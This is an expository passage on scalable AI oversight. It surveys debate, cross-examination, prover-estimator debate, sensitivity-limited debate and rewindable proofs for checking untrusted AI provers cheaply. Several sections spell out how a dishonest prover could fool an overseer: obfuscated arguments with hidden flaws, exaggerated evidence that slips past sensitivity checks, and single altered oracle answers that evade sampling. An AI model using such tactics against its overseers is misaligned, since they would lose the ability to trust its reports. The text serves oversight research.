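Canetti and colleagues extended the approach to choosing the better of two models when the true answers are hard to obtain, a problem closer to AI oversight. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction takes a laboratory experiment. With two competing provers, one of them honest, the overseer needs only one experiment to choose a model whose error rate is, with high probability, at most slightly above that of the better one. With a single prover, it would need to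 run almost every possible experiment. But the computing the provers need may grow exponentially with the size of the inputs, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this if some standard assumptions about hard problems hold.

### Cross-examination

Splitting a dispute takes many rounds, but *cross-examination* can achieve the same result in one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported the idea in *Writeup*, after research at OpenAI in late 2019. A debater can question separate copies of its opponent that haven't seen one another's answers. The copies will contradict each other unless they all follow one fixed account, so a dishonest debater can't adapt its story to each new question.

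In the simplest version, the prover writes the whole account down:

1. The prover writes out every step of its work, ending with the answer.
2. The critic either accepts the answer or names one step that does not follow from the steps it relies on.
3. The overseer reads that step and the ones it relies on. If the step is wrong, the critic wins. Otherwise the prover wins.

Suppose a prover adds up 1,000 invoices and records the running total after each one. The final total is wrong, and the critic points to invoice 611, where the prover added 75 to 48,210 and wrote 48,385. The overseer does one addition, sees that the result should be 48,285, and rejects the total without looking at the other 999 steps.

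This works because the total can only be wrong if at least one addition is wrong. If every step follows from the ones before it, the total is right, and a critic loses whichever step it names. If the total is wrong, an honest critic can find a bad step by redoing the sum. It doesn't have to find the first mistake or work out how the mistake affected the total.

### How little the overseer has to read

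Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate an overseer needs to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits the overseer can read, from the input and the transcript together, and still be sure of reaching the right verdict when one side plays honestly.

Their basic result concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and any computation on inputs of a fixed size can take this form. If the circuit has *s* gates, the prover writes down the output of every gate and the critic names one gate. The overseer reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then the output that the prover claimed for it and its two inputs. The total is at most

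log₂ *s* + 3.

For a million gates this is 23 bits, 20 for the gate's number and three for its values. For a billion gates it is 33 bits. The debaters could instead follow the dispute down through the circuit one gate at a time, as in the prime game. That takes about as many bits as the circuit has layers, so about 1,000 bits for a million-gate circuit with 1,000 layers.

The overseer can't do much better than this. An overseer who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can look in at most 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, those places must include every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ *n*. Letting the overseer choose bits at random, with up to a one-in-three chance of error, saves at most three bits. Proving that some problem in NP needs even log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also prove that it needs circuits of at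 least 8*n* gates. That would be a breakthrough, since the best such bound known when the paper appeared was about 5*n*.

By the main theorem, an overseer who reads O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log *n*, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing the overseer, for each input size, notes of polynomial length that are the same for every question of that size.

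One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the overseer's own work. In an ordinary PSPACE debate, the overseer reads the whole transcript and then runs the procedure H. Instead, the prover can write out H's computation gate by gate, the critic can name a faulty gate, and the overseer can check only that gate. Since H needs only polynomially many gates, O(log *n*) bits are enough to identify one. The other half relies on the fact that an overseer who reads so few bits can look in only polynomially many places. The AIs can therefore leave out the rounds the overseer would never read, and the overseer's instructions fit in the notes.

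Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries, however hard the problem is, but that figure is the minimum. The theorem guarantees some multiple of it, which depends on the problem. If H needs *n*³ gates, cross-examination requires reading 63 bits, which is still very little.

### What the count leaves out

The count excludes the work of the two AIs. In the million-gate example, the prover writes a million values and the critic reads them all. The theorem about PSPACE/poly also assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power, as the 2018 paper did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the overseer can read as little when the AIs have realistic limits.

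The count also doesn't measure how long a person needs to settle the disputed step. Checking one gate takes a few seconds, but checking a step in a real argument, such as "this trial was too small to be informative", might take an afternoon. Irving and colleagues worried about steps that the overseer doesn't understand. They imagined a proof thousands of pages long in which one AI says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By the end of the debate, the overseer has to judge a single inference about "forgetful functors" without knowing what a forgetful functor is. They thought a person who knows some mathematics might manage by checking the logical form of the inference, but they expected readers to be uneasy about this and proposed testing it. A long debate could also be hard to follow even if each step is simple.

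Debate can make the 1,000-claim report much cheaper to check, but the overseer has to rely on the critic to find the errors. Suppose a critic can tell true claims from false ones for $1 each, the same as the prover spends to make them. Reading the report then costs $1,000 in computing. If ten claims are false and the critic names them all, the overseer can confirm the errors for $2,000, instead of spending $200,000 to check every claim. But when the critic has no more objections, it may still have missed some false claims. Random audits of the claims it accepted are a weak test. If the critic named only five of the ten false claims, the overseer would have $9,000 left for 45 audits, which would have only about a 20% chance of finding any of the other five. Planted errors test the critic better, because the overseer knows how many there are to find.

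### Why human judgment has to count as an oracle

A theorem seems to make the second AI unnecessary. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that a fast overseer can decide by questioning a single untrusted prover. The overseer can therefore decide the same problems with one prover as with a debate, at least when every step of the computation is mathematical.

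The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also produce a number when x is 7, so the overseer can test the prover's claims at random values, where a false claim almost always gives the wrong number. But this test doesn't work if one step of the computation is to ask a lawyer whether a contract clause is fair, because there is no formula for the lawyer's answer. The lawyer reads the clause as text, which a computer stores as 0s and 1s, and can't say whether the clause would be fair if some of those 0s were 7s.

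A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Human judgment fits the definition of an oracle well, since the overseer can ask a person a question but can't write out the person's reasoning as a circuit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE does not relativize, since it is false for some oracles. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain the difficulty with using a single prover. If the final answer depends on every one of the oracle's replies, one false reply can change it, so the overseer has to check them all. One example is the question of whether a 10,000-clause contract has an odd number of unfair clauses.

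A critic removes this difficulty by naming the clause on which the prover misreported the lawyer's view, so the overseer has to ask the lawyer about only that clause. The debate theorem relativizes because the AIs' moves never require anyone to look inside a step. The AIs narrow the dispute to one step, and if that step is a question for a person, the overseer asks it. UK AISI's alignment team has even said that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to matter for AI safety.

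Chen and colleagues are less satisfied with debate because it needs two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. They show that a single prover can be enough if the computation is robust or the oracle has a suitable mathematical structure.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem allows debates that an honest AI could win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, which rules this out. If solving a problem takes T steps, an honest AI on either side can win using on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the overseer consults it at most once.

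The protocol is cross-examination in which some steps are human judgments. Where the work needs a human opinion, the prover predicts in writing what a person would say. The critic can challenge any prediction, and the overseer asks a real person only after a challenge. The number of human judgments therefore stays the same whether the document is a one-page letter or a 1,000-page law. The saving could be large for contracts, where a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

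People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover oracles that answer at random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The prover might say that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. To turn this into a yes or no, each AI picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and record "yes" if the result is at most 0.75. The draw is fair as long as one AI is honest, so a dishonest prover can't choose the noise itself. If the critic thinks 0.75 is wrong, it stops the debate, and the overseer asks a sample of people the question.

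The guarantee depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in the oracle's probabilities. Let K be a number such that changing these probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. K is small when the answer is an average over many opinions, but very large when it depends on whether the number of "yes" opinions is odd. The overseer needs on the order of K² human answers, regardless of the argument's length.

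The number of answers the overseer needs does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. For K = 1, the overseer in the published protocol must collect 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers about the disputed step, or roughly 20 million, to detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, so the overseer would have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. The proof was meant to show that the number of answers stays constant, and a practical version would need a weaker guarantee or a better method.

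A more basic limit is that the prover must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. It might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, none of which a person can assess directly. If justifying each step takes another 1,000 steps that a person could judge, the full argument has a million steps. A longer chain of shortcuts could make the argument too long for any AI to produce.

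One remedy is for the prover to write out the 1,000 shortcuts and expand only the one the critic chooses, for a total of 2,000 steps. This works only if the critic can identify the wrong shortcut. A dishonest prover may be able to build an *obfuscated argument*, in which both AIs can tell that there is a mistake but neither can find it.

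## What if neither AI can find the flaw?

An AI can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the prover divides the range up to the square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because an AI that could keep picking the right interval could factor the number. If the critic guesses, the prover divides the chosen interval into 1,000 smaller ones, and this repeats until one number is left. The overseer almost certainly finds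 that this number does not divide RSA-2048, so the prover wins.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano used this number to illustrate obfuscated arguments. They didn't expect the trick to work with factoring itself, because the critic could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find the bad interval therefore proves nothing. They worried more about arguments whose difficulty is less obvious, which had come up in their experiments with people.

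### Obfuscated arguments in human debates

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics than the debaters. They recruited the judges online, tested them for attention and critical reasoning, and kept only those who got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

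The recipe starts from an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then defends it in the same way, by picking another sub-claim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

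Honest arguments did not look very different. One had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

The team published examples rather than success rates, and Barnes said in the comments that they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if those experts could find the errors. Barnes has since said that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The experiments show that capable people ran into the problem without looking for it, but not how common it would be among trained AIs.

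### Why cross-examination doesn't help

The recipe has an exact version in logic. Suppose the prover wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that both AIs think is equally likely to be true or false, such as that a particular, very distant digit of π is even. It then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Together these sub-claims imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but neither AI knows which, because that depends on whether A is true.

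The prover can split both sub-claims again with two more such statements, B and C:

1. If B, then A.
2. If sub-claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If sub-claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

The first two prove A, and the last two prove "if A, then F". Whatever the facts about A, B and C, exactly one of the four is false, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, one of the 1,024 sub-claims is false.

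Cross-examination worked for the 1,000 invoices because the critic could redo the sum, but here the critic has nothing to redo. If it names a sub-claim at random, it loses 1,023 debates out of 1,024. Questioning separate copies of the prover doesn't help either, because they all give the same account.

A dishonest critic can say "there is a mistake, but I can't find it" about a valid proof with 1,024 steps. Checking a random step is unlikely to show the overseer whether the critic is lying, because the step will be correct if the proof is valid and almost certainly correct if it is false. If the overseer believes the critic anyway, completeness is lost, since no long argument would be accepted. Ignoring the critic means giving up soundness, because some false proofs would be accepted.

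Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it is wrong. The argument must therefore be either short or robust enough that only many errors together could overturn its conclusion.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to avoid this restriction that resembles planting errors to test a checker. The critic multiplies two large primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the prover whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, the critic can prove the answer is wrong, which shows that the prover claims knowledge it doesn't have. The method needs planted problems that the prover can't tell from real ones, and for some kinds of problems nobody can make them. For example, producing a cryptocurrency mining puzzle together with its solution is about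 as hard as solving one.

### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the second AI has to do. It no longer looks for the false sub-claim. It is an *estimator*, which only states how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. A debate runs as follows:

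1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and the prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
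3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and combining the marks gives a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the earlier probability minus the result. If it said "about right", it earns nothing.
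5. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim for the next round, with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the current claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The overseer needs one human judgment per debate.

Now suppose the prover tries the four-part argument for F. The estimator can tell that one sub-claim is false but not which, so it gives each a probability of 75%. It also rules out all four being true, which is consistent with its view that F is false. If the prover challenges one of the 75% probabilities as too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 once, averaging zero. Challenging it as too high also averages zero. The prover could gain on average only if it had information about the error's location that the estimator lacked. The prover also misses the opening reward,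 because the estimator gave F a probability near zero.

An honest prover collects the opening reward if the estimator can't profit by doubting true claims. Suppose a claim is true and the estimator gives it a probability of only 60%, an error of 40 percentage points. If its probabilities for the sub-claims imply that the claim is true, they contradict the 60%, and the prover, who said "too low", wins 0.4 on average. To avoid this, the estimator has to doubt the sub-claims too. Suppose that in this argument it can justify a 40-point error only by being at least 10 points wrong about some sub-claim. The prover moves to that sub-claim, where the rules make the stakes four times higher, so the estimator loses as much for a 10-point error as it would have lost for a 40-point error before. The estimator can delay the loss from round to round, but only until the last round, when a person gives the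 true answer.

### Stability

That argument works only if doubt about the main claim requires a fair amount of doubt about some sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *stability*. In the version of July 2026, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims can change the probability of the main claim by at most

ρε.

In the example, ρ was 4. The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so the estimator gains nothing by spreading its doubt.

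An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000. An estimator could give the conclusion a probability of 60% while putting each step only 0.04 percentage points below certainty. If the stakes grow by a factor of four, errors this small would not be enough for the prover to recover its losses.

Only the prover needs the argument to be stable. If a dishonest prover offers an unstable argument for a false claim, the estimator can still assign probabilities that the prover can't beat. But an honest prover whose only argument for a true claim is unstable may not earn its reward. An overseer who wrongly assumes arguments are stable will therefore miss some true claims, but won't start rewarding false ones.

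This changes if the developer creates stability by combining votes from several pieces of evidence on each sub-claim. The method, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, works when the pieces are independent. Ten news reports based on one press release are not independent, because an error in the release would appear in all ten votes. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so safety here depends on someone else having checked.

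The July 2026 revision of the paper fixes an error in the first version's main theorem and changes the definition of stability. The 2025 definition required errors to shrink from the sub-claims to the main claim. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) write that someone who believes each sub-claim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. The revised definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but the developer may then have to run more debates.

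With d levels, an honest prover earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) of the stakes in the last round. A prover that answers only 90% of questions correctly earns at most 90% of that, plus a small term that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest reward is 1/256 of the stakes, so answering every question correctly earns about 1/2,560 more than answering 90% correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal.

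The soundness proof has a larger gap between theory and practice. It builds an estimator by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the true answers. Few corrections are needed, so the finished estimator isn't much more complex than the prover. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, so a developer can't follow this procedure and has to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator. The limit on complexity also assumes that each claim is split into few sub-claims, because the bound on the estimator's size grows at least fourfold with each additional sub-claim. Ten sub-claims multiply the bound by about a million, and 99 multiply it by a 60-digit number.

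The estimator also needs roughly the same knowledge as the prover. When a commenter asked what happens if only the prover can find the flaw, Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

### Random checks with the right weights

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Its main example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. The prover goes through the papers and says which ones meet both conditions.

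Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers do, so the prover has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those it says are supportive. A critic that picks one of those at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie, even if it has no idea which papers the prover lied about.

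Suppose the prover says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single lie would reverse the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, the critic may reject such an argument as too sensitive, and the prover then loses the debate.

The measure of sensitivity comes from the theory of queries and is called *fractional block sensitivity*. To compute it, give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of lies that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the critic picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to these weights, it picks a lie with a chance of at least

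1/ρ.

If 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, at least 17 of those must be lies if the claim is false. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the condition, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support the claim, each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. ρ is the same quantity as in the revised definition of stability. The robust computations for which a single prover can be enough are a special case in which the weights are equal.

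At each level, the prover splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic computes ρ and either rejects the argument as too sensitive or picks a sub-claim at random, which the prover has to defend at the next level. After d levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. If the original claim is false, each random pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim, so the prover loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

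With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one debate in 4³ = 64. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, a full check would cover 99³ = 970,299 of them. The saving depends heavily on how clear the prover's evidence is:

| What the prover says at each level | Fewest lies that could reverse it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 sub-claims are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
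| 55 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 99 of 99 are true, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

An honest prover with a sufficiently robust argument never loses, so the overseer can reject a claim after one loss, as long as the human judge makes no mistakes. If each debate has a one in 64 chance of catching a false claim, the overseer needs about 190 debates to catch it 95% of the time. At $200 per human judgment, as in the 1,000-claim report, those debates cost $38,000, compared with about $194 million for a full check. A $10,000 budget pays for 50 debates, which catch a false claim a little more than half the time.

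The overseer could also hold only one debate and rely on a fine. If the effort of honest work again offsets half the reward, the deterrence condition for audits requires a fine of 31 times the reward when the chance of detection is one in 64. A fine that large would make training noisy.

### What the two protocols guarantee

Prover-estimator debate guarantees soundness on average over many questions, so the estimator could be badly wrong about a few unusual ones and still meet the guarantee. This may be acceptable for training, which rewards average behaviour, but the overseer learns little from it about any one important claim. Li and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee, so the one-in-ρ^d chance of exposure applies to every false claim.

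The protocols also differ in what each AI must know about the other. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to the strategy that does best given that the other will see it and respond as well as possible. In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits first, because the proof builds an estimator to match a particular prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training the estimator several times for each adjustment to the prover, so that the prover always faces a good response.

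A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is dominant for both sides when a suitable argument exists. The critic follows the same rules against every prover and doesn't have to predict what the prover will do. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they ran no training experiments.

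This critic also needs very little knowledge. It has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims well enough to choose a good sample of them for checking, but it doesn't have to judge whether any of them is true.

### Why a better protocol would have to look inside human judgment

If the critic only takes samples, a cleverer critic might seem able to do much better. Li and colleagues proved that it can't if human judgment is a black box. They let an honest critic work with the overseer, see the whole tree of sub-claims, and talk to the prover as much as it likes. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the overseer and critic ask the oracle *m* questions in total, then for some false version of the claim their chance of accepting differs from that for the true version by at most

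m/ρ^d.

To be right 95% of the time in both cases, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, or 58 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. The protocol uses 190 debates, about three times this minimum.

The proof places the lies where the overseer and critic are least likely to look. Suppose the claim is true and they have some plan for choosing their *m* questions. However they spread these questions over the final sub-claims, there is some set of answers that they have at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about, and changing only those answers makes the claim false. Unless they ask about one of the changed answers, they see the same thing as before.

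The limit counts the critic's questions as well as the overseer's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate. In that method, the overseer asks a person only once, but both AIs have to go through all 970,299 final sub-claims.

A person's judgment on one question can help predict their judgment on another, but treating human judgment as a black box rules this out. For example, if a reviewer rejects three papers from one laboratory because of the same faulty instrument, a critic can guess what the reviewer will say about a fourth. Li and colleagues conclude that debate protocols can handle a wider class of problems only if they drop the black-box assumption. They doubt that human judgment could be opened up as completely as the proof of IP = PSPACE requires, but leave open whether a weaker assumption might be enough.

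### True claims with fragile arguments

Mathematical proofs are the clearest loss. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps has ρ = 1,000 and exceeds any reasonable limit on sensitivity, even if every step is correct. In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the theory behind prover-estimator debate but said that it did not solve the examples from 2020. In her view, the problem had always been to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both does not distinguish them. The proof that a primality test works is long and needs every step, but mathematicians who understand it could quickly locate any error. A protocol that recognised such understanding could accept the proof and still reject the argument about factors, but nobody has found one.

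For mathematics, another solution is to require computer-checked Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest. This would cover only the October manuscripts that came with Lean code.

Where each step depends on human judgment, an overseer loses less than it seems by rejecting fragile arguments. If people judge each step correctly 99% of the time, they judge all 100 steps of an argument correctly only 37% of the time, so the overseer had little reason to trust the conclusion anyway. Researchers who combine many studies already test for fragility by leaving out one study at a time and seeing whether the result changes.

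But the rule can give a prover a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support a claim. A prover that says so loses at once. If it says that 66 do, the argument passes the sensitivity test, and in a debate with one level, the critic picks one of the 16 lies only 24% of the time. The theorem of Li and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee that an honest prover wins applies only when the true answers make a robust argument. An overseer would need to let the prover report that the evidence is too close to call, and to reward this at least as much as exaggerating.

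Some knowledge has no suitable argument to support it. Barnes mentions unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without examples of translated text. Its translations may be good, but they are based on patterns in a huge amount of text, and the model may not be able to turn those patterns into a short, stable argument that a person could judge.

The most worrying losses are probably claims that something has no flaw. A program is secure only if every part is secure, so the sensitivity of a claim that it is secure grows with the number of parts, and checking many of those parts takes expert judgment rather than a formal proof. Both protocols are far better at handling the opposite claim, that the program has a hole, because it needs only one insecure part and its sensitivity can be as low as 1.

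## Can one untrusted AI be checked cheaply?

Every form of debate relies on one of the two AIs to be honest. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that this gives the overseer a powerful AI on its side from the start, whereas oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI can be trusted. Without that help, the overseer must check a single prover using only a small number of queries.

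### Why one altered answer defeats a cheap check

In general, such an overseer cannot do much better than check everything. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved this for a *random oracle*, whose answer to each question is a coin toss, made once and then fixed. Take again the question of whether a contract with 10,000 clauses has an odd number of unfair ones, and suppose the lawyer's verdicts are as unpredictable as coin tosses. A dishonest prover can proceed as follows:

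1. It picks one clause at random.
2. It does exactly what an honest prover would do, except that it reverses the lawyer's verdict on that clause.
3. It sends the overseer whatever messages result, along with the wrong answer.

An honest prover would send the same messages if the lawyer had really ruled the other way on that clause. The claim would then be true, and completeness obliges the overseer to accept it. The overseer can tell the two situations apart only by asking the lawyer about the altered clause. If it asks *v* questions out of *t*, and accepts honest provers with probability *c*, it accepts this false claim with probability at least

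c − v/t.

With *c* = 1 and 100 questions, that is 99%. To get it down to 5%, the overseer has to ask about 9,500 of the 10,000 clauses.

A longer conversation doesn't help. Neither does assuming that the prover has limited computing power, because cheating this way takes hardly more work than answering honestly. Barbara and colleagues also proved that when the claim is that some piece of evidence exists, the prover's messages must be about as long as the evidence, even if the overseer may ask far more questions than it takes to check that evidence.

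### Checking a robust computation

The proof depends on a question whose answer changes with every single verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the task. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A false result then needs more than that fraction to be wrong, and *q* random checks miss every wrong answer with probability at most

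(1 − ε)^q.

For ε = 5%, 90 checks have about a 1% chance (0.95^90) of missing. The number of checks needed grows with 1/ε but does not depend on the size of the computation. If the result depends on 10,000 human judgments at $200 each, a full check costs $2 million and 90 checks cost $18,000. With a million judgments, 90 checks would still be enough. The $10,000 budget from the 1,000-claim report would pay for 50 checks, which have at most an 8% chance of missing.

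For a simple count, this is ordinary sampling, but the method also covers computations in which earlier answers determine later questions. In a medical review, for example, the prover might first be asked which trials are sound, and later questions might cover only those trials. One lie at the beginning can change every later question. Under the definition of robustness, each answer is therefore judged against the question the prover actually reached, even if an honest prover would never have reached it.

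The prover must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the overseer will check. Suppose 4,000 out of 10,000 verdicts are favourable and the prover claims 6,000 are. If the overseer first names the 90 verdicts it will check, the prover can report those truthfully, place its 2,000 lies among the other 9,910, and pass every check.

The prover could commit by handing over its complete record, but the overseer may not have time to read it or repeat the calculations. In one of the protocols by Chen and colleagues, cryptography does this work:

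1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It compresses the record into a short fingerprint called a *hash tree*. It can later reveal any entry and show that it belongs to the fingerprint, but it can't change an entry without breaking the cryptography.
3. Using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, it proves that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
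4. The overseer picks entries at random, the prover reveals them, and the overseer puts the same questions to the oracle.

The overseer checks the purely mechanical steps with Kilian's method, so it uses its queries only to check answers from the oracle. A version without cryptography works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it needs more queries when the questions come in many successive stages.

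The protocol rejects a result after a single mismatch, which is a problem when the oracle is a person. To save human time, the prover would have to predict most verdicts instead of asking for them. A prover that predicts 99% of verdicts correctly has an error rate well below 5%, so its result is right, but it passes 90 checks without a mismatch only 40% of the time. The overseer could instead make 300 checks, more than three times as many, and allow up to eight mismatches. The honest prover then passes more than 99% of the time, while a false result passes about 3% of the time.

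Chen and colleagues don't need robustness if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The impossibility proof relies on changing one of the oracle's answers and leaving the others alone. That can't be done to a low-degree polynomial, because two different polynomials of degree *D* agree on at most *D* inputs. The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes its questions and another, F, that encodes the answers. If the answers are correct, F(u) equals O(G(u)) for every number u, where O is the oracle. The overseer tests this at one random u, which takes one query. If both sides of the equation have degree at most a million and u can take 2^100 values, false answers pass the test with probability below 10^−24.

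G(u) is usually not a question anyone would ask. A lawyer can't answer it, just as a lawyer can't assess a clause in which some of the 0s are 7s. A database can, once someone has extended it into a polynomial, but each value of the polynomial may depend on every entry, and whoever runs the database has to compute those values. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

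### Restoring the prover to a saved state

Hash trees rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues question whether AI oversight should depend on such assumptions while AI systems are getting better at attacking them. They replace the fingerprint with the overseer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The overseer can do this to a model, but not to an outside contractor, because it controls the computer that runs the model.

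In a *rewindable proof*, the prover works out its record but doesn't send it. The overseer saves the prover's state, asks for one entry, and restores the saved state before asking for another. The restored state contains no trace of earlier questions, so each reply can depend only on that state and the current question. The possible replies therefore form a fixed table, as if the prover had committed to its record. Cross-examination uses the same idea when a debater questions separate copies of its opponent.

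The computation still has to be robust, and the overseer still needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. But the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and the prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the original computation. The overseer has to read the description of the computation once in advance but can reuse that work for many inputs.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, in an experiment modelled on the one in the 2018 debate paper. The oracle was again a classifier that sees only six pixels of an image. For each of 50 images, the prover collected the classifier's verdicts on many random sets of six pixels and reported whether a majority favoured a particular digit. The number of verdicts ranged from 256 to about 67 million (2^26). Typically, around 30% of the verdicts could change without affecting the result.

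The overseer needed a median of about 76 queries to keep the probability of accepting a false result below one in a trillion, a bound that comes from the proof. The table gives times as multiples of the time it takes to run the computation directly.

| Verdicts in the computation | Overseer's queries | Overseer's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
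| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The overseer was faster than a direct run when the computation needed about seven million verdicts or more. The threshold is this high because both methods looked up the classifier's verdicts in a table, which takes almost no time. If each verdict were a human judgment costing $200, using the overseer would save money even on the smallest computation, which would need 76 judgments ($15,200) instead of 256 ($51,200).

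But an overseer doesn't need a prover to find the majority verdict. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, it could estimate the majority by sampling about as many verdicts itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, which they did not test. They also chose images on which the result was robust. Their prover was an ordinary program, and they did not count the work of saving and restoring its state. Restoring a large model would require copying its state before every query.

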